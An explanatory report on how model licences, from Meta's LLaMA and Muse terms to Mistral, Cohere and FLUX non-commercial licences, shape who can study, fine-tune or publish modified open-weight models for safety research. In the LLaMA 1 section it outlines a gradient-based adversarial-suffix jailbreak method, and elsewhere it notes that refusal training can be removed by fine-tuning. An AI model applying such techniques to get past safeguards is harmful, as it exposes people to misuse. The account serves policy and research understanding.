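# Research-only and non-commercial model licences, and who can study or modify frontier AI models

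## What a model licence controls and what safety research needs

When a developer lets other people download an AI model, it attaches a model licence, a legal text that sets out what they may do with the model and on what conditions. Many developers use a standard software licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allows almost anything. Others add a non-commercial clause, which forbids commercial use without separate permission, or write their own licence, under which research is free but the company keeps some or all of the business rights. A term that splits the rights this way is called an asymmetric use clause. Meta's first LLaMA model had one in 2023, and large models such as MiniMax M2.7 and Kimi K3 had versions of it in 2026.

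These licence terms affect AI safety because people outside the developer do much of the work of testing whether a model is dangerous, and some of the work of making it safer. Some of them work at universities and others at firms that charge for the service. A university can sometimes run an experiment for free when a firm would need a contract to run the same experiment on the same files.

### Weights, and what prompting leaves out

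A language model turns text into text through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations that the developer sets by training the model, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. They are stored in files, and anyone with the files and powerful enough computers can run the model, examine how it works and change it.

Most users never hold a model's weights. They use ChatGPT or Claude, or write software that sends requests to the company's machines through an API. The company decides which version answers, can monitor requests and ban users, and can retire the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts it as a benefit that no data goes back to the provider and that the provider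 cannot alter the user's copy. AISI also counts this loss of control as a risk. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the downloaded weights, but a holder can often undo it easily. The licence is therefore one of the few controls a developer has after release, and it can be enforced only through the law.

Researchers sort outside access into levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on one's own data). White-box access gives a full view of the internals, including the activations (the intermediate values a model computes as it handles an input) and the gradients (how much the result would shift if each number in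 the model changed slightly). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) divides access slightly differently, putting custom fine-tuning in a separate class with training data, source code and internal documents.

For closed models, the developer decides who gets access and how much. Outsiders often get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which names as exceptions AISI, its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has white-box access without needing an application or a relationship with the company, but still lacks the training data and internal documents.

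### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence allows. An open-source licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share the work for any purpose without asking permission. Those four freedoms come from the free-software movement. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also applies them to AI.

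The Open Source Initiative counts a whole AI system as open source only if, in addition to using a permissive licence, the developer releases the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of how it built the data. The initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes researchers who put new information into the training data of Olmo, a model from the institute Ai2, and then watched the model memorise or forget it. They could not have done this with the weights alone. Few developers release this much material. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the definition requires. Some safety research is therefore impossible even under the most permissive licence, because the developer has not released the necessary materials.

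The terms "open source" and "open-weight" have no settled usage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people often call models "open source" when "open-weight" would be more accurate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a popular model ranking, uses "open source" for models under Apache and MIT licences and "open weights" for those under non-commercial or company-written licences. By contrast, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reserves "open-weight" for models that come without restrictions but may lack code or data. A reader who sees "open-weight" in a press release can therefore infer little beyond the availability of the model's files.

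### How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

The most capable models on sale are closed, so these licences cover models that are somewhat behind. The size of the gap depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, based on when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index built for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

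This kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. For earlier flagships, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Three months is probably a low estimate of the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, gives an average of four months overall in May 2026 but six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. AISI's July estimate for cyber was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, using nine benchmarks, including two held-out ones that developers could not have trained on.

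Open models seem to lag a good deal further on held-out tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Amazon (2026) published figures with Ergo that show a similar split. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's own unpublished coding tasks, Kimi scored 58.6 and Fable 5.2 scored 78.7. Amazon has a product to sell, and Ergo ranks first among open models on its tasks, but it has less reason to bias the comparison between two competitors.

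A researcher with downloaded weights is working with a model close to the best closed models on sale three to eight months earlier. That is recent enough that the findings could plausibly apply to current systems, but the model does not help researchers study anything that first appeared in the newest closed models.

### The rights a licence grants and the limits it adds

The four freedoms correspond to the rights in a licence. Using a model means running it, and studying it means examining how it works. Modifying it includes fine-tuning it, merging it with another model or compressing it, and produces a derivative model. Sharing it means passing on copies, changed or unchanged. A developer can grant some of these rights and withhold others.

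A model licence can also reach further than a software licence usually does. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes in its scope the text a model produces, and any new model that somebody trains on that text. The limits that developers add fall into five kinds, and one licence may combine several:

- By type of user. The licence admits academics, say, or approved applicants, and leaves out everyone else.
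- By purpose. The non-commercial clause belongs here, and what counts as commercial differs from licence to licence.
- By size. A scale threshold is a number of users or an amount of revenue above which the licensee needs permission or takes on extra duties.
- By what happens to outputs. An output clause limits the use of a model's answers to train or improve other models.
- By conduct. A conduct clause forbids certain uses or content whoever the user is. The Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, are the best-known family built around such clauses.

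Suppose a small company that sells safety testing downloads a model, trains it to refuse requests for malware, and sells the improved version to banks. If the model is under Apache 2.0, the company can do this as long as it passes on the licence text, keeps the existing notices and marks the files it changed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights, and lists the conditions on redistribution so completely, that a developer has no legal room to add limits on use. If the model were instead under CC BY-NC, the non-commercial licence from Creative Commons, the company would need the developer's permission to sell its version. A university lab could do the same training and post the result free of charge, with credit to the developer.

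### Four research activities

Red-teaming, which means probing a model for harmful or unreliable behaviour in order to report or fix it, needs the fewest permissions. In its simplest form it needs only the right to use the model, which can be through a hosted service. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, a typical limitation of depending on a service. Their requests also looked like requests for help with hacking, so a conduct clause with no exception for testing could forbid them.

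*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that black-box methods, such as prompting, have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour).

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Researchers need the weights, or a developer willing to give them access to the internals, and the right to use and study the model. AISI notes that some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on access to weights. Researchers can do this work on a private machine without distributing anything, so a licence that permits research in general terms will normally cover it. It may not cover someone who examines a model for a paying client.

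Safety researchers need the right to modify a model in order to fine-tune it. Some fine-tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests, behave reliably or resist misuse. Other experiments train the refusals away to see what the model could do if someone else removed them. This gives a more reliable upper bound on dangerous capabilities than prompting a model that still has its refusals. Both kinds of fine-tuning may train one model on answers generated by another, in which case the output clause in the licence of the model that generated them also matters.

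Researchers need the right to share derivatives to publish a modified model for others to check, and this is the activity a restrictive licence can most easily block. Without that right, they can still publish the training method, but anyone who wants to verify the claim must repeat the training and pay for the computing, and the copy may not behave like the original. If the modified model has had its refusals removed, there is a safety argument against publishing it, because anyone could then use it.

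### Seven groups in different positions

The same clause can leave one researcher untouched and stop another. Seven groups cover most of the cases:

- University labs are the users that most research exemptions have in mind, though company funding or a spin-off can complicate their position.
- Non-profit institutes do similar work without a university's name, and some take payment for evaluations.
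- Independent researchers may have no institution at all, which matters if a licence asks for an affiliation.
- Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI have no product to sell, but they are not academic either.
- For-profit safety firms are companies paid to test, explain or secure AI models. Their research may be identical to a university's, and it is also their business.
- Rival AI developers do safety research on other companies' models, and are the group that a releaser has most reason to keep out.
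- Hosting providers run models on their own machines and sell access to them. Few people own hardware that can run the largest open-weight models, so a clause that keeps hosts away can also cut off a university lab with no commercial purpose of its own.

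## Meta's licences, from LLaMA 1 to Muse Glimmer

Between 2022 and 2026 Meta tried most of the available ways to license a language model. It first gave weights to researchers who applied for them. It then wrote its own licence, which allowed most commercial use. In 2026 it released a small model under Apache 2.0 and a much larger one under new restricted terms. The clauses that matter for safety research also changed, and university researchers did not always gain when Meta relaxed the terms for business.

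| Release | Who could use the weights | Rule on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | Approved applicants, for non-commercial research | Non-commercial research only |
| LLaMA 1, February 2023 | Approved applicants, for non-commercial research | Non-commercial research only |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Anyone except companies with more than 700 million monthly users | No use to improve other language models |
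| Llama 3, April 2024 | Same as Llama 2 | Same as Llama 2 |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Same as Llama 2 | Free to use, but a released model trained on them needs a name starting with "Llama" |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Same as Llama 2, but also excluding licensees based in the EU | Same as Llama 3.1 |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Anyone, under Apache 2.0 | None |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Anyone, with "limited commercial terms" | Meta's announcement mentions none |

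### Weights by application: OPT-175B and LLaMA 1

In May 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, and Meta presented OPT as a way for outsiders to study a model of that size directly. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the full model. Meta considered applications from academics and from people at government bodies, civil society organisations and industrial research laboratories. The licence allowed only non-commercial research and ruled out some purposes, including military use and any research related to surveillance.

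LLaMA 1 followed in February 2023 on much the same terms. It came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. A lab with one good server could therefore experiment on a model close to what had been the state of the art a couple of years earlier. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told a US Senate committee under oath that the release did not authorise commercial use, and that Meta "kind of vetted the people who could download the model".

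These terms suited universities, non-profit institutes and most government bodies, although the ban on military and surveillance work might have caused problems for an institute that tests models for national security risks. Independent researchers had less to put on the application. A for-profit safety firm could apply as an industrial laboratory and publish its findings, but it could not sell tests of the model or a hardened version of it. Rival developers were also eligible, because the criteria did not exclude the research arms of Google or OpenAI.

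About a week after Meta announced LLaMA, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users share files directly between their computers. Another person then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Meta sent takedown notices for some copies but could not recall the rest. It kept the application process and defended it as a balance between responsibility and openness. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had weighed the risks before the release.

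The leak let many more people get the files without giving anyone new permission to use them. A student who had downloaded the torrent could run the same experiments as an approved professor, but had no licence to do so.

### What researchers built on LLaMA 1

In March 2023 a team at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and called the result Alpaca. Generating the examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 cost less than $500, and the training cost less than $100. In the team's own small blind comparison, Alpaca did about as well as text-davinci-003.

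Stanford said it restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and the team had not built adequate safety measures. The team published its data and training code straight away, but asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights.

A group from several universities, including Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, and called the new model Vicuna. To comply with Meta's licence, the group at first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Anyone who already had LLaMA's weights could add the differences to them to obtain Vicuna.

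Safety researchers soon used both models for work that needs white-box access. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard looked for where activations inside LLaMA models differed between true and false statements, then shifted those activations in the "true" direction while the model was answering. This raised Alpaca's rate of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

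In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used Vicuna to attack other companies' models. Their method adds a string of odd-looking text to the end of a harmful request. It uses the model's gradients to find changes to the string that should make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Strings optimised on Vicuna also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but much less often on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers could not have computed the strings this way through an API, so a non-commercial release led fairly directly to the discovery of a weakness in closed commercial products.

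It is hard to say how much of this research depended on the leak. University teams qualified for official access, so the leak probably mattered less to them than to independent researchers and hobbyists. The research-only licence seems to have inconvenienced established academic labs mainly when they came to publish a modified model.

### Llama 2 and the 700-million-user threshold

In July 2023 Meta stopped vetting users. Users of the official Llama 2 repository on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, still had to give Meta their contact information, but they no longer had to be researchers. Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* let almost anyone use, change, share and sell the model. A for-profit safety firm could now sell a hardened version, which LLaMA 1's terms had forbidden.

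The exception was for licensees whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release, who had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, identified the social media rivals this affected. Snapchat had reported 750 million users that year, forecasters expected TikTok to reach 834 million, and the Chinese app WeChat had passed 700 million in 2016. Google, Microsoft and Apple also exceeded the threshold on any plausible count.

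This clause is headed "Additional Commercial Terms", but its wording makes no exception for non-commercial work. Under the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, Meta may grant or refuse the separate licence as it likes, and until it grants one, "you are not authorized to exercise any of the rights under this Agreement". Those rights include running and modifying the model. Meta used the same words for Llama 3.2. Read literally, the clause required an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind to get Meta's permission before loading Llama 2 and looking at its activations, even for a paper that Google would give away.

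Llama 2 was stricter in this respect than LLaMA 1, where the same researcher could have applied for access as a member of an industrial laboratory. The clause also counts the users of a licensee's affiliates, so it restricts a small research subsidiary whenever it restricts the parent company.

Some details narrow the clause. Meta applies the threshold only on each model's release date, so a company that grows past 700 million users later seems to keep its rights to that version. People who receive a Llama model inside a finished product are exempt, so an employee of a large company can use a Llama-based chatbot, but the exemption does not help someone who needs the weights. The licensee is the person who accepts the terms, or their employer if they accept on its behalf. An engineer at Google who downloaded Llama 2 at home for a private project could reasonably argue that Google was not the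 licensee.

OpenAI and Anthropic were well below the threshold in 2023. Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, told Robison that ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million monthly users. The clause therefore did not apply to two of the companies that did the most safety research on language models. That may have changed for OpenAI by the time Meta released Llama 4. OpenAI reported about 500 million weekly users around then, so its monthly figure could have been close to the threshold.

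It is harder to establish what researchers at the largest companies did. Microsoft Research fine-tuned Llama 2 to make Orca 2, a pair of small reasoning models released in November 2023. Microsoft was Meta's partner for the Llama 2 launch, so it very probably had permission. The revised version of Zou and colleagues' paper includes attacks on Llama 2 that use the model's gradients. Two of the paper's six authors worked at Google DeepMind, but their co-authors at Carnegie Mellon were allowed to run the model, so the paper is not evidence that anyone at Google had the weights.

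There seems to be no public record of Meta refusing a research licence to a company over the threshold, or of a safety project that stopped because it lacked one. Separate licences are private, so the lack of a record is weak evidence either way. The clause may have had little effect on research because Meta granted the licences, because university collaborators did the hands-on work, or because the large companies had good models of their own to study.

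Meta declined to comment on the terms when Robison asked. In the same article, Rajesh Kandaswamy of the research firm Gartner thought the threshold was meant to stop large technology rivals from benefiting from Meta's work. Andrew Cornwall of Forrester, another research firm, suggested that it encouraged cooperation from partners "too big to sue or buy". Under either explanation, Meta would have little reason to object to a rival's safety paper, but it did not write an exception for one.

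### The ban on improving other models

The output clause affected far more people than the user threshold did. Meta forbade licensees to use Llama 2 or its output "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 itself and models derived from it. The ban applied to every licensee, including a university with no commercial interest.

LLaMA 1's licence also covered the model's output, but an academic could train a different model on that output as long as the work was non-commercial research. Llama 2's licence removed that option, though it allowed commercial use of the model.

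Soon after the release, an open-source maintainer argued on a forum that the clause made Llama 2 much less useful for AI safety research but left the risk of misuse as high as under an open-source licence. The maintainer based this argument on three kinds of ordinary alignment work.

The first example was training with AI feedback. Typically, one model writes two answers to a prompt and a second model judges which is better, often using a written list of principles. The judgments then become training data for the first model. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known method of this kind. If Llama 2 judges answers from a model in a different family, the developer is using Llama 2's output to improve another language model, which the clause forbids.

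Automated interpretability is a less clear case. Researchers who examine a model's internals can find thousands of features, which are patterns of activation that seem to correspond to a topic or concept. There are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers give a language model examples of text that trigger each feature and have it write a label. Labels alone don't improve a model, so a team that only publishes them would seem to be within the terms. The terms become a problem if somebody uses the labels to improve the model, for example by finding a feature linked to deception and suppressing it. The maintainer made the same qualification.

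The last example was training a small model on synthetic data, which is text written by a larger model. Researchers do this to get a cheap first indication of whether an idea works, as the Stanford team did with Alpaca. Under Llama 2's terms, they could train another Llama 2 model on its output, but not a model from a different family.

The objection seems right about AI feedback and synthetic data, but the exception for Llama 2's own derivatives makes it less serious. Llama 2 came in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so a lab could use the largest as a judge or teacher for the smallest and test most methods that way. But it could not check whether a result held across model families, and a safety technique that works only on relatives of one model is not worth much. Researchers could always red-team Llama 2, fine-tune it or study its internals.

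The Llama 2 licence did not define "improve", and this vagueness may have been a bigger problem than the clear cases. For example, a safety firm might use Llama 2 to write attack prompts and run them against a client's model. Training the client's model to resist those prompts would break the rule. It is much less clear whether the firm would break it by only writing a report that the client then used to fix the model. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise against almost any project that combined Llama 2 with another model.

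The maintainer expected many individuals to go ahead anyway, as they had with LLaMA 1, and thought the real risk was to organisations that Meta might want to sue. If so, the clause would have discouraged institutions with legal departments more than anonymous hobbyists, which is a poor way to determine who does safety research.

Meta gave Robison no reason for this clause either. Lambert guessed that the company had done some research on its competitors and wanted "a little bit of control" over who used the model and for what. The clause fits that explanation, since the threshold kept out the big platforms and the output clause stopped smaller AI developers from using Llama 2 to build a competing model.

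### From a ban to a naming rule

Llama 3, released in April 2024, kept the ban on using its outputs to improve other models. Meta dropped the ban three months later with Llama 3.1 and told developers about the change in its announcement. The company promoted the largest version, which had 405 billion parameters, as a teacher for smaller models, and the ban would have undermined this main selling point.

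Llama 3.1 replaced the ban with a condition, shown in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two texts. Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to create or improve an AI model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. Llama 3 already had a naming rule for models built with its weights, and Llama 3.1 extended it to models that used its outputs but not its weights.

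All three of the maintainer's examples became possible under these terms. The naming rule applies only to models that somebody distributes or makes available, so a lab that keeps its model to itself doesn't have to follow it. A lab that publishes its model has to use the Llama name. This is a minor burden for most researchers, but the name can mislead. For example, a student model from another family that had one round of training on Llama's judgments would carry Llama's name without containing its weights.

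Anyone who passes on Llama's weights, changed or unchanged, must also include a copy of the licence and a text file with an attribution notice. They must display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the documentation or somewhere similar. The naming rule caused more annoyance. In *llama3.1 license restrictions*, a post to Meta's team on Hugging Face, a developer complained that Meta had kept the rule from Llama 3 after much argument.

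Llama 2 and Llama 3 stayed under their original licences after the change, so a researcher who wants to repeat an older experiment with the same model is still bound by the old ban. That ban covered Meta's newest general-purpose open-weight models from July 2023 to July 2024.

### Llama 4 and researchers in the European Union

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which take images as well as text, from the European Union, citing what it called the unpredictable regulatory environment there. That September it added the exclusion to the use policy for Llama 3.2, where it applied only to the versions that could process images. All the Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 were multimodal, so the exclusion covered the whole generation.

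According to IntuitionLabs' *open weight ai model licenses*, Meta withholds the Llama 4 licence from any individual domiciled in the EU and any company with its principal place of business there. It exempts end users of a product or service that contains the model.

As with the user threshold, the rule withholds the whole licence, so it makes no difference that a project is non-commercial. A doctoral student living in Munich may try to jailbreak a Llama 4 chatbot that somebody else runs, but has no right to download the weights, fine-tune them or examine the activations. It is less clear whether the rule covers the university, since a public university is not a company in the usual sense, but the researchers themselves are individuals living in the EU. The wording also seems to exclude staff of the European Commission's AI Office, whose job includes supervising such models. The exclusion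 does not apply to AISI, which is British.

For safety research, the EU rule is probably the widest restriction Meta has written since it stopped vetting applicants. The user threshold affected a few companies with plenty of models of their own, while the EU rule affected every university lab, non-profit institute, independent researcher and safety firm in 27 countries, with no exemption for non-commercial work. Researchers in the EU could still use the text-only Llama 3 models, or models from other developers.

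### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark

Llama 4 was the last generation of Llama before Meta changed direction. In April 2026, Meta's new research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, introduced Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the model was proprietary, although Zuckerberg promised open models later.

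The first of them, Muse Glimmer, came out on August 10, 2026. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version* quotes Meta's announcement that it was releasing the weights "under a permissive Apache 2.0 license". In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called the licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has none of the restrictions described so far. Researchers at Google, researchers at Stanford and the student in Munich all have the same rights to the model. A lab can use Glimmer to evaluate any other model, label its training data or help train it, and can give the resulting model any name.

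Glimmer is a small model, however, with 30 billion parameters. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta compressed it from about 55 gigabytes to under 20 so that it runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Its small size helps interpretability researchers, who may need to run a model many thousands of times while recording its internal state, but makes it less useful for finding out what the most capable systems might do. In Meta's own tests, Glimmer beat two open models of similar size, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, on half of about two dozen benchmarks.

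Meta trained Glimmer partly on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models. This is distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The Llama 2 licence had barred others from distilling Llama 2 into models outside its family. Zuckerberg defended distillation in an essay released with Glimmer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes his argument for protecting the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He was discussing American policy on Chinese developers, who are accused of distilling American models, and did not mention Meta's old clause, which is hard to reconcile with that principle.

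In August, Meta also promised to open the weights of the far larger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released them a little over nine weeks later, on October 15, under the name Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence terms in one sentence. The weights come under a new Muse Model License, not Apache 2.0, and its "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model without paying. "Many" implies that some developers will have to pay or ask, but the announcement does not say which ones. It also mentions neither a research exemption nor a regional exclusion. Nebius, a Dutch company, was among those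 that offered the model from the first day. This might mean that Meta has dropped the EU rule, but Nebius is also a major supplier to Meta and could have its own agreement.

Meta expects people to modify the model. It recommends a PyTorch tool called TorchTitan for further training, and PyTorch lists support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Meta also describes open-weight releases as "part of how safety work advances across the field". Some modified copies are already public, including *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a compressed version from the software company Unsloth. Unsloth labels it with the Muse licence, so anyone who downloads it should expect Meta's terms to apply.

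Hardware may exclude more researchers than the licence does. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer. Meta says it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory, so a modestly funded lab could prompt it and do some interpretability work. Fine-tuning the whole model would take far more hardware. Researchers who only need to prompt it can use one of seven hosting services that Meta named at the launch, including Together AI and Fireworks AI.

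Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model when it came out, a position that Amazon's Ergo has since taken. Three days earlier, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, a stronger model whose weights it has not released. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", for reasons of both safety and capability. Five weeks before that, Zuckerberg had told an interviewer that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

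## Three meanings of non-commercial use at Mistral, Cohere and Black Forest Labs

Other developers adopted non-commercial licences after Meta dropped its own. Mistral AI, a French company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, sell language models to businesses. Black Forest Labs makes FLUX, a family of text-to-image models. All three have released weights that outsiders may use only for research or other non-commercial purposes, but each defines those purposes differently. MiniMax added another definition in 2026.

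A licence can define non-commercial use by who the user is or by what the use is for. University labs will usually qualify under either definition. For a safety firm, whether staff may open the files at work can depend on which definition the licence uses.

| Licence | Main test | Testing by company staff | Publishing a modified model | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Non-Production License | Purpose and setting | Allowed outside live products | Not in the course of a commercial activity, even free | Not derivatives |
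| Mistral Research License | Purpose, with exclusions by employer | Not as part of their daily work | For research only, and never by a commercial entity | Research only |
| Cohere's CC BY-NC with use policy | Main purpose | Allowed if the main aim is not commercial | Allowed if the main aim is not commercial | Non-commercial only, according to Cohere staff |
| FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1 | Purpose, and whether the user gets paid | Allowed outside live products | Allowed for non-commercial purposes, with notices | Any purpose except training a competing model |

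### Mistral's two licences

Mistral introduced its Non-Production License in May 2024 with Codestral, a model for writing code. Willison (2024) quotes the main clause and calls the licence "extremely restrictive". People may use the model and its derivatives for testing, research, personal or evaluation purposes, but not in live products. They may not supply either in the course of a commercial activity, even for free.

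Codestral's licence is restrictive for someone who wants to build a coding assistant but fairly generous for a safety researcher, because the clause covers testing, research and evaluation, whoever employs the researcher. A company's red team could probe Codestral on its own machines. The licence also does not count outputs as derivatives, as IntuitionLabs points out, so the ban on supplying derivatives does not seem to cover the code that Codestral writes.

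The later Research License is much stricter. *Model weights*, a list in Mistral AI's documentation, puts Ministral 8B, Mistral Large and Pixtral Large under this license. Under its first condition, use must be solely for personal, scientific or academic research, must be non-profit, and must have no direct or indirect connection to commercial activities or business operations.

Mistral then gives examples that depend on who the user is. Company employees and contractors may not use the model in their daily tasks or in any activity meant to generate revenue, including a test or proof of concept. A commercial entity may not distribute the model, its derivatives or its outputs, even for free.

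The rule about daily tasks does the most damage to safety research, because research is the daily task of a safety firm's researchers. If one of them and a professor ran the same experiment for a joint paper, only the professor would have a licence. Meta had at least considered applications from industrial laboratories for access to LLaMA 1.

The words "solely" and "indirectly" could also cause problems in universities, because Mistral does not explain whether a company-funded doctoral stipend or a lab's plan for a spin-off makes the use commercial. It does not define "commercial entity" either, which matters to a non-profit institute that charges for evaluations. The courts of Paris would have to settle disputes over these terms.

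Readers can easily soften these terms. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) builds on a Mistral 8B model, which is ordinary academic use, but summarises the licence as allowing use "primarily for research and individual purposes", where Mistral wrote "solely".

The Research License also limits the use of outputs to research. A university could publish Mistral Large's answers to dangerous questions, but a firm that generated the same answers could not use them to build a filter for sale. If the firm took the answers from the university's published data and never used the model, the licence might not bind it, because using outputs does not count as accepting the agreement.

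Mistral also says in its documentation that it has not tuned its released models for safety, because it wants users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. Under the Research License, companies need a separate agreement to do that work as part of their business.

### Cohere and the word "primarily"

Cohere released Command A, a 111-billion-parameter language model, under the Creative Commons CC BY-NC licence and added a use policy. In the model card, Cohere calls it an "open weights research release" but also describes it as optimised for demanding enterprises.

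Cohere's licence keeps the Creative Commons definition, under which a use is non-commercial if it is "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". People may therefore test the model, study its internals, fine-tune it and publish the result, whoever their employer is, if their main aim is not commercial. The word "primarily" also allows a secondary commercial benefit, so a university project with some industry funding would qualify more easily than under Mistral's terms.

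A safety firm's motives are harder to rank, because it may publish research both because the findings are useful and because they attract clients. Testing Command A for a paying client looks commercial on almost any reading, but a free technical report by the same team could count as either commercial or non-commercial.

It is not clear that Cohere's non-commercial term covers a model's outputs. In *Question*, a Hugging Face discussion started by mrfakename, a member of Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, replied that the term covers both hosting the model and using its outputs. But the licence restricts material derived from the model only where copyright law would require permission, and it is doubtful that an ordinary chatbot answer meets that condition.

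Cohere's use policy is more specific and forbids users from generating synthetic data for commercial purposes, including to train, improve or benchmark derivatives of the model. A firm that used Command A to write attack prompts for a client's security test would seem to break this rule, even if nobody trained anything on the prompts. The policy opens by stating Cohere's belief that independent research is vital to "robust assessments of risks".

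### Black Forest Labs and indirect payment

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* covers the company's "[dev]" models, the versions it releases for development work. It expressly lets for-profit companies use them for testing, evaluation and non-commercial research and development outside live products. The user must not receive any direct or indirect payment from the use. The licence also rules out training other models for commercial purposes and any use that generates revenue or affects end users.

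A company's red team therefore has clearer permission here than under Cohere's licence or Mistral's Research License. Some public bodies have less clear permission than companies do. The definition has separate categories for personal use, commercial entities and charities. The personal category mentions research for the benefit of public knowledge, but it seems to exclude anything connected to "employment responsibilities". A state university or a government institute such as AISI may be neither a business nor a charity, and its staff test models as part of their job, so they may not fit any of the three categories.

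Black Forest Labs almost certainly did not mean to exclude them. The company explains on a model page hosted by NVIDIA that it released the weights of an earlier model, FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], under a non-commercial licence to support outside research and development. A careful university lawyer might still ask for written confirmation.

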